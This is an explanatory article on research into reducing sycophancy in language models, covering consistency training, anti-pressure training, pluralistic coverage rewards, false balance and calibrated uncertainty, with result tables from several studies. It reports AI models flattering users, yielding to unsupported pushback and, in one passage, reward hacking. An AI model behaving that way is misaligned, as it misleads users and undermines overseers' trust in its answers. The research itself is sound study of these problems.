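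which is the squared distance between the two sets of numbers. The average covers only the text at the end that both prompts share, because including the other positions made training unstable. Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying the clean activations directly into a small Gemma model as it read wrapped prompts. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying.

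The third method builds preference pairs, with the model's answer to the clean prompt as the preferred answer and its answer to the wrapped prompt as the rejected one. The developer can then apply DPO without an annotator.

Irpan and colleagues trained models on science and reasoning questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They tested the models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion.

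| Model | Before training | Output method | Activation method | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 73.0 |

The output and activation methods performed about equally well on the Gemma models, and neither changed accuracy on ordinary questions by more than 2.5 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash was already fairly resistant to sycophancy, and the activation method's gain on it was within the margin of error. Preference pairs worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini more sycophantic, so using them on a large model probably requires careful testing.

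### The minimum-wage user

Suppose a developer applies the output method to the user who says that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs. The clean prompt might ask how a higher minimum wage affects employment. The developer trains the model to give its answer to that prompt both to this user and to the one who says that minimum wages never destroy jobs. No annotator has to choose a view, but the model learns to give everyone whatever view it expressed in answer to the clean prompt.

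Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that consistency methods assume the model behaves well on clean prompts, and that if it doesn't, these methods could make it consistently unsafe. A developer can check a model's clean answers to exam questions against an answer key, but questions about the minimum wage have no such key. The audits of reward models also suggest that a model's answers to clean prompts may well lean to one side.

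Sycophancy partly hides such a lean. Imagine that a model gives the "few jobs" answer to 80% of neutral questions and follows the user's stated opinion 60% of the time, and that users are evenly divided. Before training, the share of users who get the "few jobs" answer is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 62%

After perfectly successful consistency training, 80% of the model's answers favour "few jobs". Among users who believe that minimum wages destroy jobs, the share rises from 32% to 80%. The model's opinion has not changed, but it now gives that opinion to far more people. Training could also strengthen the lean. If the developer samples the clean answers at random, 80% of the targets favour "few jobs", but if the developer stores only the model's most likely answer to each question, all of them could.

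If the clean answer sets out both sides or gives a reasonable probability, consistency training preserves that too. Consistency training is therefore a useful last step after the developer has trained the model to answer neutral questions well, but it cannot replace that training.

Someone must also write the clean prompts, which leave out the user's opinion. This is easy when the opinion is a separate sentence, but harder when it is part of the question, as in "Since minimum wages destroy jobs, how should my city help the people who lose them?" Removing the opinion there changes the question. And if the user is a restaurant owner who mentions that she cut two shifts, removing everything she said about wages also removes that evidence.

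The method can make sycophancy worse if the starting model already flatters people. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) found that consistency methods reliably reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored, but increased sycophancy. Africa and Mani point out that the sycophantic replies followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while the reward hacking took many forms. A method that reinforces whatever a model does consistently could therefore strengthen the flattery.

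### Tests on political and moral questions

The closest test on contested questions compares models' responses across political topics instead of across users' opinions. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matching requests about opposite sides of American politics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. They measured whether the model used the same rhetoric for both requests in a pair, and whether it gave both substantial help. A model needs to do well on both measures, because it could do well on the first by hedging about everything and on the second by arguing for whatever the user requests.

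For the training, Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic. It then scored the trained model's answers on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), with the highest reward for a 3. To discourage evasion, Phan and colleagues multiplied this reward by a second one for helpfulness:

reward = reward for balance × reward for helpfulness

Training rewarded only helpfulness on a separate set of prompts. With about 500 prompts of each kind, Qwen3-14B, an open model, improved from 20.9% to 61.5% on matching rhetoric and from 51.6% to 95.1% on helpfulness. GPT-5.5, rather than the judge used in training, did the final scoring, so the gains do not depend on that judge.

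This is good evidence that consistency training can change how a model handles political topics, but weaker evidence that it can do so without passing on an opinion. The trained model's policy preferences moved toward the centre, although the training did not target them. Phan and colleagues warn that if Gemini's left-leaning and right-leaning answers are lopsided, the trained model will learn to treat that slant as balanced. They also note that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus position. On a settled but politicised question, the midpoint could be false balance. They expect their method to leave consensus positions alone, but this seems to depend on what the two reference answers contain.

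They also suggest a version for sycophancy, in which one reference answer comes from a sycophantic model and the other from a contrarian one. This might work for questions about the minimum wage. It would work badly when a user correctly says that humans are warming the planet, because the best answer is to agree, not to take a position halfway between agreement and opposition.

On moral questions, a model can become more consistent without becoming less sycophantic. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained to argue moral questions using its own judgements as the reward. After training, the model reached a verdict more often, and its verdict flipped about half as often when a question was presented differently. But sycophancy did not fall in any training run, and the model became more willing to accept the user's framing. According to the paper, the reward encouraged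 the model to reach a verdict, and the easiest premise to use was the one already in the prompt. If a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat "given that animals can't really suffer", such a model might give a firm, consistent answer based on the user's mistake.

### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

A sycophantic model changes its answers too easily, but training it to change them less may also make it ignore good reasons to change. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), Ma, Zou and colleagues test for these two problems separately. They ask a question and record the model's answer. If the answer is right, they push back without evidence ("I think the answer is X. Are you sure?") and count how often the model abandons it, which they call unsupported yielding. If the answer is wrong, they give the model a note with evidence for the correct answer and count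 how often it corrects itself, which they call rational updating. They repeat the second test with the user presenting the same note as a personal belief.

The experiments tested four open models on four sets of questions, covering common misconceptions, obscure facts, true-or-false claims and mathematical word problems. Each model was trained with DPO in two main ways. Anti-pressure training used only examples in which the model should keep a correct answer. Joint training added examples in which it should accept evidence. The table gives the changes for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. Less yielding and more updating are improvements. The first updating figure is for evidence given in a neutral note, and the second is for the same evidence from the user.

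| Questions | Anti-pressure: yielding | Anti-pressure: updating | Joint: yielding | Joint: updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 / −3.0 | −20.8 | +11.9 / +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 / +11.3 | −46.9 | +13.5 / +20.1 |
| True-or-false claims | −32.9 | −53.7 / −48.9 | −26.4 | +0.9 / +9.7 |
| Word problems | −25.9 | −18.3 / −53.2 | +11.1 | +7.3 / −0.2 |

On the true-or-false claims, anti-pressure training reduced yielding by 32.9 points and updating by 48.9 to 53.7 points. If only yielding had been measured, the training would have looked successful, although the model had lost most of its ability to learn from a correction. On the obscure facts, the same model yielded less and updated more. The results possibly differed because a true-or-false claim has only one alternative answer, which makes "never switch" an easy rule to learn, but the experiment did not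 test this.

Anti-pressure training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, and Ma and colleagues found a trade-off in 9 of those 12. Their count includes small losses, such as one case where updating fell by only 1.2 points when the user supplied the evidence and improved by 5.0 points with a neutral note. In the other four combinations, all with Qwen3 8B, anti-pressure training increased yielding. That model had been the most resistant to pressure before training.

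Joint training did better and removed the loss on true-or-false claims for Llama 3.1, but the two behaviours still failed to improve together in 7 of the 16 combinations. Ma and colleagues think this is because the behaviours share parts of the model. On the misconception questions, 32 to 45 of the 50 internal units that contributed most to one behaviour were also in the top 50 for the other.

Consistency training has a similar drawback. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions of it, including the output and activation methods, on two small models. The tests used exam questions that the models got wrong on their own, and the user suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models accepted both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. Afterwards they accepted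 both much less often, and the drop was about as large for correct suggestions as for wrong ones.

This is what the models were trained to do, since the loss is smallest when the user's suggestion has no effect. It is also less worrying than the result from Ma's team, because the users in this experiment gave no reasons, and without them a model that does not know the answer can hardly tell a correct guess from a wrong one. Gupta and colleagues also tried using the correct answers to choose the training targets, but this weakened the models' resistance to wrong suggestions as well as to right ones.

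The training may also have been narrower than it looked. All the training prompts put the user's suggestion before the question. When the suggestion came at the end of the prompt instead, the activation method removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions. Placing suggestions at several positions during training reduced this problem, but correct suggestions still lost their influence.

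### Whether the two behaviours can come apart

More recent models show the same connection without any special training. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how often models changed their answers to exam questions when a user suggested another answer and when a reliable source did, such as an expert or a textbook. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and the source's 98% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%. Opus looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejected most suggestions from sources that it had good reason to trust.

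They also gave the models system prompts that warned against deferring to the user and did not mention other sources. Models that deferred less to the user as a result also deferred less to experts and textbooks. In two open models, they then found 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. This reduced sycophancy and left general abilities nearly intact, but the models also became less responsive to reliable sources, even when those sources were right.

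These results suggest that factual sycophancy is often a useful behaviour taken too far, in which a model treats what it reads as evidence but gives the user's word too much weight. If so, models need to be trained to give the user's word the right weight, which is harder than training them to resist it. This may not apply to moral questions, because Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism supports excessive validation of users' subjective judgements or moral views. A developer might be able to reduce that kind of flattery without making the model too resistant to users on factual questions.

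The length of the reply also affects how bad the trade-off looks. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four small open models exam questions and challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3 4B was limited to 96 tokens (roughly 70 words), it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%.

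Whether a challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is its initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

With long replies, Qwen3 4B's accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points (0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136). With short replies, it fell by 1.3 points, which was within the margin of error. The challenge is more likely to lower accuracy when the model is already very accurate, because it has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to lose.

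Lee also found that abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones shared an internal signal when replies were short, but apparently not when the model could finish its reasoning. This is hopeful because it suggests that part of the trade-off comes from forcing models to answer too quickly. However, Lee did not retrain the models, so it is uncertain whether anti-sycophancy training would do less damage if the model could reason first.

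### When the user has a good argument

Losing the ability to update is a bigger problem on contested questions than on settled ones. Suppose a user presents evidence that is three times as likely to exist if her claim is true as if it is false, which should triple the odds of the claim. If the model thought the claim 1% likely, it should now think it about 3% likely, and ignoring her would make little difference. If it thought the claim 50% likely, it should now think it 75% likely, and ignoring her would leave its estimate 25 percentage points too low. A model that never changes its mind will rarely go wrong with people who think the Earth is flat, but it will go wrong much more often with a labour economist who has found a flaw in a wage study.

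Some evidence in a prompt may already be familiar to the model. One user might cite the California study by Clemens and colleagues, and another might cite Dube's. If the model's view already takes both studies into account, neither citation should change it much. A model that shifted toward whichever study the user mentioned would be following the user's opinion indirectly. New evidence, such as a study published after the model's training or a report from the user's own restaurant, could justify a larger change.

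The tests of updating do not capture this difference. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, the evidence always supported the correct answer, so moving toward it was always right. On the minimum wage, somebody would have to decide how far each argument should move the model, and an annotator who dislikes minimum wages may find Clemens's study more persuasive than Dube's. The methods that Gupta and colleagues list as promising also require questions with known correct answers. In one of them, Wang and colleagues made the user's hint correct half the time and rewarded the model for correct answers, and the model maintained its performance when the hint was right.

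Developers could modify consistency training by removing only the user's opinion from the clean prompt and leaving her evidence in. If a restaurant owner cited two lost shifts as evidence about a wage law, the clean prompt would report the lost shifts and ask what they suggest about the law, without mentioning her view of it. The model would then learn to give the same answer to any owner who reported the same facts, whatever she thinks of the law. This might also correct a bias that Ma and colleagues found in all four models they tested, which on average accepted the same evidence less often when the user presented it as a personal belief. For Qwen3 8B, the rate fell from 54% to 40%. The model would still use its own judgement to decide how much weight to give the two lost shifts, so any bias in that judgement would remain.

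## Experiments in training models to present the range of views

Consistency training is only useful if the model already answers neutral questions well. On the minimum wage, a developer could train the model to present the main views, so that no annotator has to mark one as correct. Researchers can now measure how many views an answer includes, and one team has used such a measure as a training reward.

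### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways in which a model could reflect disagreement among people.

The first is Overton pluralism. In political science, the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues use the term for the set of all reasonable answers to a question, meaning those for which the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive, or with which a large part of the population would agree. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers in one response. If a user said that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs, the model would reply that some economists find job losses and others find almost none, and that people also disagree about whether higher pay is worth some lost jobs.

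A steerable model adopts a particular view on request. It would defend the increase if the user asked for a trade unionist's view and attack it if the user asked for a free-market economist's. This is useful for someone preparing for a debate, but a model that treated every stated opinion as a request for that opinion would be sycophantic.

A distributional model gives each answer as often as some chosen population does. If the population were the economists' panel that voted on a $9 minimum wage, the model would agree with the user in about a third of its answers, disagree in about a third, and say it was uncertain in about a quarter. This suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but a user who asks once gets only one of these answers, more or less at random.

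Matching a population's views can also hide sycophancy. If users are split evenly between two views and a model agrees with each user, its answers match the population perfectly, but no user reads an opposing view. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) therefore argue that disagreement has to be visible within each conversation. They want a model to point out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable views, and to change its position only when given a reason.

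Overton pluralism is therefore the most promising of the three aims for anti-sycophancy data, and ordinary training may already move models toward it. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that models' answers seem less varied after alignment training largely because each answer is longer and combines information that the original model spread across several answers.

### Coverage and validity

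Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, recommend two measures for this kind of answer:

coverage = supported views in the answer / all supported views

validity = supported views in the answer / all views in the answer

A view is "supported" if people hold it or regard it as defensible. Suppose there are four supported views on raising the minimum wage, which are that increases eliminate many jobs, that they eliminate a few, that they eliminate almost none, and that they are worth having even if they eliminate some. An answer lists five views, three from this list and two unsupported. Its coverage is 75%, because it includes three of the four supported views, and its validity is 60%, because three of its five views are supported.

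Both measures are necessary because a model can increase coverage by listing as many views as possible, including unsupported ones. If four views are supported, an answer that lists 20 views including those four would have 100% coverage but only 20% validity.

The results also depend on how researchers divide up the views. Suppose the answer covered three of four supported views and left out the view that an increase eliminates almost no jobs. If researchers split that view in two, according to whether employers absorb the cost or raise prices, the answer covers three of five views and coverage falls from 75% to 60%, even though neither the answer nor anyone's opinion has changed.

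### How much of the range models cover

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured coverage by asking people whether they felt represented. They recruited 1,208 Americans, chosen to match the population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. The 60 questions covered politics, religion, work and family, and were meant to involve values more than facts. Each participant did three things for each of three questions:

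1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They read answers from eight language models and rated how well each represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. They voted on at least ten other participants' statements, choosing agree, disagree or neutral.

The researchers used the votes to group participants who agreed and disagreed with the same statements, and treated each group as one viewpoint. They counted a viewpoint as covered if its group rated the answer at least 4 on average. A model's score is its average coverage across the questions.

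The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Satisfying only one group per question would have scored 0.17, which implies roughly six groups per question. The models therefore typically satisfied two or three. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it would raise the score to only 0.69.

A group may give an answer a low rating because it states the group's view briefly or unconvincingly, so these scores do not mean that the answers left out the other views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also suggest that ratings are noisier in large groups, since people who share a view may disagree about whether an answer expresses it. The benchmark does not measure validity, so including views that nobody holds does not directly lower an answer's score.

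Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a version of the score that weights each viewpoint by the size of its group. On gun control they found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only two of them, one held by 61% of participants and the other by 5%, would score 0.33 without weights and 0.66 with them. The unweighted score is better if the aim is to inform users about every view, and the weighted score is better if the aim is to leave as few people as possible unrepresented.

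An answer can cover many views and still seem slanted. Models with higher coverage on the 15 political questions tended to be ones that people in another study had judged less neutral. The correlation was −0.41, but with only seven models this is weak evidence of a trade-off. A bland centrist answer can seem neutral because it omits most views.

Coverage can also fall when users give their opinions. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, split comments from about 1,200 Reddit discussions into separate claims and checked how many appeared in models' answers. The models covered fewer claims when the prompt revealed what the user believed. Reddit's users are disproportionately male, so the claims are not a fair sample of public opinion, but this matters less when comparing the same model's answers with and without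 the user's belief. A developer who trains a model to present the range of views in response to neutrally worded questions would probably also need consistency training, so that the model still presents that range when the user takes a side.

### Rewarding a model for covering more views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small open models to give several views without being told to. They started with a public collection of social situations, each with a list of perspectives that a language model had written and people had reviewed. They removed near-duplicates and had a language model add perspectives until every situation had at least five.

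The models first learned from example answers to list the perspectives and then summarise them. In the next stage, a model wrote several answers to the same prompt, and a program gave each answer a reward with three parts:

- up to 1.5 points for coverage, the share of the reference perspectives that the answer includes
- up to 0.3 points for uniqueness, the share of the answer's perspectives that are distinct from one another
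- up to 0.2 points for following the format

The program then compared each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

To measure coverage, a small text-comparison model scored the similarity between each perspective in the answer and each reference perspective. A pair counted only if each was the other's closest match and they were similar enough. This rule stopped one vague sentence from counting as several views. When Fu and colleagues dropped it, one trained model's score on situations with five perspectives fell from 54.6 to 39.4.

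The table compares models that were told to give several perspectives with trained models that were not told to. The first test uses situations from the same collection as the training data and scores, from 0 to 100, how strongly the answers imply the reference perspectives. The second test adapts Poole-Dayan's benchmark, using a Gemini model to estimate the ratings people would give.

| Model | Own test, instructed | Own test, trained | Overton benchmark, instructed | Overton benchmark, trained |
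|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | not trained | 0.441 | not trained |

Training helped every model on both tests, but much less on the second. Qwen3 8B improved by 73% on the first test and 27% on the second. Qwen2.5 3B improved by 72% and 10%, and on the political questions alone its score rose only from 0.258 to 0.273. Much of the gain on the first test may therefore come from learning what perspectives in that test's collection look like. GPT-5.4, a far larger model, still did best on the second test with only an instruction.

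The uniqueness reward was necessary because without it, the 3B model's answers kept getting longer during training, which Fu and colleagues interpret as padding to gain coverage. But when they gave uniqueness as much weight as coverage, the same model's score on situations with five perspectives fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

The reward does not include validity. Under its formulas, the answer about the minimum wage with three supported views and two unsupported ones would earn as much as an answer with only the three supported views, provided all five were distinct. A developer could fix this by adding a reward for validity, but unless the reference list were complete, the model would lose points for including a reasonable view missing from the list.

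Another problem is that a language model wrote the perspectives on that list, so the views it tended to produce determined most of what the trained models learned to include. Human reviewers could reject a bad perspective but were less likely to notice a missing one. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may be biased toward the values of majority groups.

### False balance

The main objection to Overton pluralism is that it encourages false balance, which gives a poorly supported view the same standing as a well-supported one. Readers may then think experts are more divided than they are.

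Sorensen and colleagues intend Overton pluralism only for questions with no established correct answer, so a model that followed their scheme perfectly would not survey the views on whether humans are warming the planet. But a model could easily make this mistake, because their definition lets an answer count as reasonable if it is popular. Many American adults doubt that warming is mostly human-caused, so their view would easily qualify even though nearly all climate experts reject it. Dearden and Hand opposed this test, the behavioural criterion, for schools because of the same weakness.

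*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three open models on climate change, vaccines and evolution, and found that they did not shift toward false balance when questioned sceptically. Training a model to list perspectives on everything could cause such a shift, and the tests that Fu and colleagues used would probably not detect it. A sensible precaution would be to include settled questions in the training data, with preferred answers that give only the established view, so that the model could also learn when to present a range of views.

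False balance can also occur within a contested question. Economists disagree about moderate increases in the minimum wage, but this does not make it reasonable to claim that no increase, however large, would eliminate any jobs. An answer that gave this claim the same weight as the California estimates would mislead the user.

### Who chooses the views, the space and the order

An answer that lists several views on a clearly contested question can still convey an opinion. The writer may leave out a view, give it one sentence while another gets three paragraphs, or put it last, after the reader has been persuaded. An answer could mention all four supported views on the minimum wage, and so have 100% coverage, while spending nearly all its length on job losses.

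If a language model chooses the views to present, its list depends on what it is able and willing to argue. *POW* (2025) found that most of the models it audited would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for positions that combine right-wing economics with social liberalism. Many people who oppose minimum wages on principle hold the second kind of position. The audited models are now old, but the same problem could affect any model that writes its own list.

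*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that existing measures of coverage do not show which topics are missing. A model that always omitted the case against minimum wages could have the same coverage score as one that omitted a different view each time, but only the first would have a consistent political lean.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose judging an answer's neutrality by how much people on each side approve of it. They first exclude any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. They define the politically neutral answer as the remaining one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. They tested this with 7,434 Americans on 20 issues, including the minimum wage. GPT-5.4 wrote balanced answers with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

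On a scale from 0 to 1, readers on the more conservative side of each issue gave the balanced answers an average approval of 0.68, and readers on the more liberal side gave them 0.69. Readers gave about 0.75 to answers that argued for their own side and just under 0.5 to answers that argued for the opposing side. The balanced answer best met the definition of neutrality on 60% of the issues.

Measuring approval from people on both sides is a useful check on opinion leakage, because people whose view got a weak paragraph would probably approve less. It can't detect false balance, since both sides might be happy with an answer that omitted an inconvenient fact. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose policy questions, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing.

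Some participants also objected to any mention of the other side. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued their own position. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". This is a complaint about false balance, but a developer who accepted it would be taking that participant's side on vouchers.

### Three ways to reduce false balance

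One remedy is to weight the views by evidence. Sorensen and colleagues suggest indicating how much support or certainty each answer has, though they noted in 2024 that language models were bad at this. On the cause of global warming, one view would get almost all the weight. On the minimum wage, the annotator's opinion could still affect the weights, but the user could at least see that the model gave one study more weight and ask why.

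The model could instead report how many experts hold each view. On the $9 minimum wage, it would report the panel's near-even split, and no annotator would have to decide who is right. But few questions have a suitable poll. A model should not guess the numbers, since Mundada and colleagues found that models were poor at ranking opinions by popularity. Weighting views by their popularity with the public, as in the second version of Poole-Dayan's score, would give popular mistakes a lot of weight.

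The third remedy, separating facts from values, seems the most useful because it reduces the need for the other two. The answer to the minimum-wage user could first give what the studies found about employment and how confident economists are, without giving equal space to claims that the evidence contradicts. It could then explain why people who accept the same estimate still disagree about the policy. Some care most about the total earnings of low-paid workers, some care most about the least skilled keeping their jobs, and some think the state should not set wages at all. The evidence on employment does not show which of these people is right, so listing their views is not false balance.

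Values cannot always be separated cleanly from facts, because moral views often depend on factual claims, such as the claim that fish cannot feel pain. An answer about the ethics of eating animals should not present that claim as a value, but it could explain why some people would still think eating fish is permissible if fish do feel pain.

### When the user wants a judgement

Another complaint about Overton pluralism is that a list of views can be unhelpful. Someone about to vote on a $20 minimum wage may already know that people disagree and may want help deciding. One participant in Stray's experiment liked an answer on gun control because "it immediately stated it's answer without trying to sugar-coat it". A model that always surveys opinions may also avoid telling users things they would rather not hear.

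Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed a training method for personal conflicts in which simulated versions of the people involved can veto a response. The model can then give advice that takes several views into account without listing them. The researchers tested the method on posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they were at fault. When the most popular Reddit reply had blamed the person asking, Qwen3 8B sided with that person in 34.1% of cases, down from 75.0%. When each party to a conflict told their own version, the model cleared both in 26.6% of cases, down from 62.9%.

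These results show that a model trained on several perspectives can be less sycophantic, but not that its verdicts are right. The standard of comparison was the opinion of Reddit users, which is itself a choice about whose opinion the model should follow. Some of the improvement could also come from the model being more reluctant to judge, since an answer that gave no verdict would not count as taking the person's side.

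For a political question, the model could give a conditional judgement. It could tell the voter that the case for the $20 minimum wage is stronger if she cares most about total pay and thinks Dube's estimates are closer to the truth, and weaker if she cares most about the least skilled workers and finds Clemens's estimates more convincing. This uses steerable pluralism for the values, which are hers to choose. She should not be able to choose the employment effect too, so the model would also need to say how likely it thinks each estimate is to be right.

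## Experiments in training models to state calibrated uncertainty

If a model gives a voter the probability that each estimate of the minimum wage's effect on employment is right, she needs it to be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims it rates 70% likely turn out to be true. Developers can train for calibration without asking an annotator to choose a view on the minimum wage, but only if they can eventually find out whether each claim was true.

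Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping a model's answers by stated confidence and comparing the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were correct. The average gap is the calibration error, so an error of 0.25 means the model's confidence is off by about 25 percentage points on average.

### Rewarding accurate probabilities

A low calibration error is not enough to make a model useful. If 60% of the claims in a test are true, a model that says "60%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone tell the true claims from the false ones. Developers therefore often train with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating the probability it actually assigns. One of the best known is the Brier score:

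penalty = (q − outcome)²

Here q is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The table shows the penalties for a model that judges a claim 70% likely.

| Stated probability | Penalty if true | Penalty if false | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
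| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

If p is the model's own estimate and q is the probability it states, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term does not depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p. The user's opinion does not appear in the formula. If p is 70%, a model that states 95% to agree with a user, or 30% to contradict her, has a higher expected penalty than one that states 70%. If she offers good evidence, p itself changes, and the stated probability should change with it.

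Some reasonable-looking formulas don't have this property. If the penalty were the distance between q and the outcome, the same model's expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so training would teach it to overstate its confidence.

### The share of experts who agree

Expert surveys can mislead a developer who uses the share of experts who agree with a claim as the probability a model should state. Suppose ten economists each think it 70% likely that a wage law reduced employment. If a survey asks them to agree or disagree, all ten will agree. "100% of experts agree" would correctly describe the vote but overstate each economist's confidence. A divided vote can be just as misleading, because five economists at 55% and five at 45% produce the same split as five at 95% and five at 5%.

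Asking the economists for probabilities and averaging them would help, but as with votes, the result depends on how independent the economists are. If all ten say 70% after reading the same studies, 70% may be about right. If each started from even odds and reached 70% through separate evidence, each one's evidence would multiply the odds by 7/3, and the combined odds would be about 4,800 to 1. A real panel is probably much closer to the first case.

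In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) show what happens when researchers confuse the two quantities. They used a dataset in which 100 people judged how each pair of sentences was related, for example whether one followed from the other. They imagined a classifier that always reports the exact split of votes, so it reports 60% when 60 people choose an answer. The usual calibration test treats the majority's answer as correct. By that standard the classifier is always right, but its confidence is often well below 100%, so it looks badly underconfident. Its calibration error was 0.25, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary trained model.

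Baan and colleagues propose instead measuring how far a model's percentages are from the human ones. This suits questions about how people would vote. It doesn't measure how likely the majority is to be right, so an answer about the minimum wage that gives both the split in opinion and the probability that the majority is right should say which is which.

### Training on questions with known answers

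*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) describes an early experiment with GPT-3, a model now long out of date. The researchers gave the model arithmetic questions and recorded how often it got each type right. If it got 30% of a type right, they labelled its answers to that type "30%". They then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 labelled answers to addition and subtraction questions.

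One test used questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. GPT-3 typically got 65% of these right, compared with 21% of the training questions, so it needed to be much more confident than it had been in training. Its average Brier penalty was 0.220, compared with 0.341 for stating the same probability every time. On multiplication and division questions, it did no better than the fixed probability (0.155 against 0.153).

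Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, extended the idea to whole paragraphs, which may contain many claims. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages:

1. A model wrote many paragraphs in response to the same request. A second model summarised them in one paragraph, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. Llama learned to write such summaries directly.
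2. Llama wrote a paragraph, and another model read it and gave probabilities for the possible answers to a related trivia question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that this reader gave to the correct answer, which is also a proper scoring rule.

The second stage rewards a paragraph according to how well it helps a reader make predictions. The trained model was much better calibrated than a version trained only for factual accuracy, and at least as accurate. The improvement held with human readers, and also on science questions and biographies, neither of which was part of the training. In one biography, the model gave 75% confidence that a racing engineer had been chief designer for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren.

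This method would suit an answer about the minimum wage, which needs different probabilities for different claims. But the first stage bases the model's confidence on how often it makes a claim. If 80% of its paragraphs say that minimum wages eliminate few jobs, the summary will express about 80% confidence in that view, even if the 80% comes from a bias in the training data. On trivia, the second stage can correct such a mistake because the answer is known. The readers were also told to ignore what they already knew, which would be difficult for someone with firm views on wages.

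### Rewarding correct answers and calibration together

Many developers now train models to reason by rewarding only correct answers. A guess costs nothing under this scheme, so models learn to guess confidently. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence and subtracted the Brier penalty from the reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model says so, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

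Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, while an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stated with 70% confidence, would score −0.21 on average.

Damani and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from many questions, so low confidence was often justified. They also tested the model on six other sets of questions, including trivia, mathematics and science.

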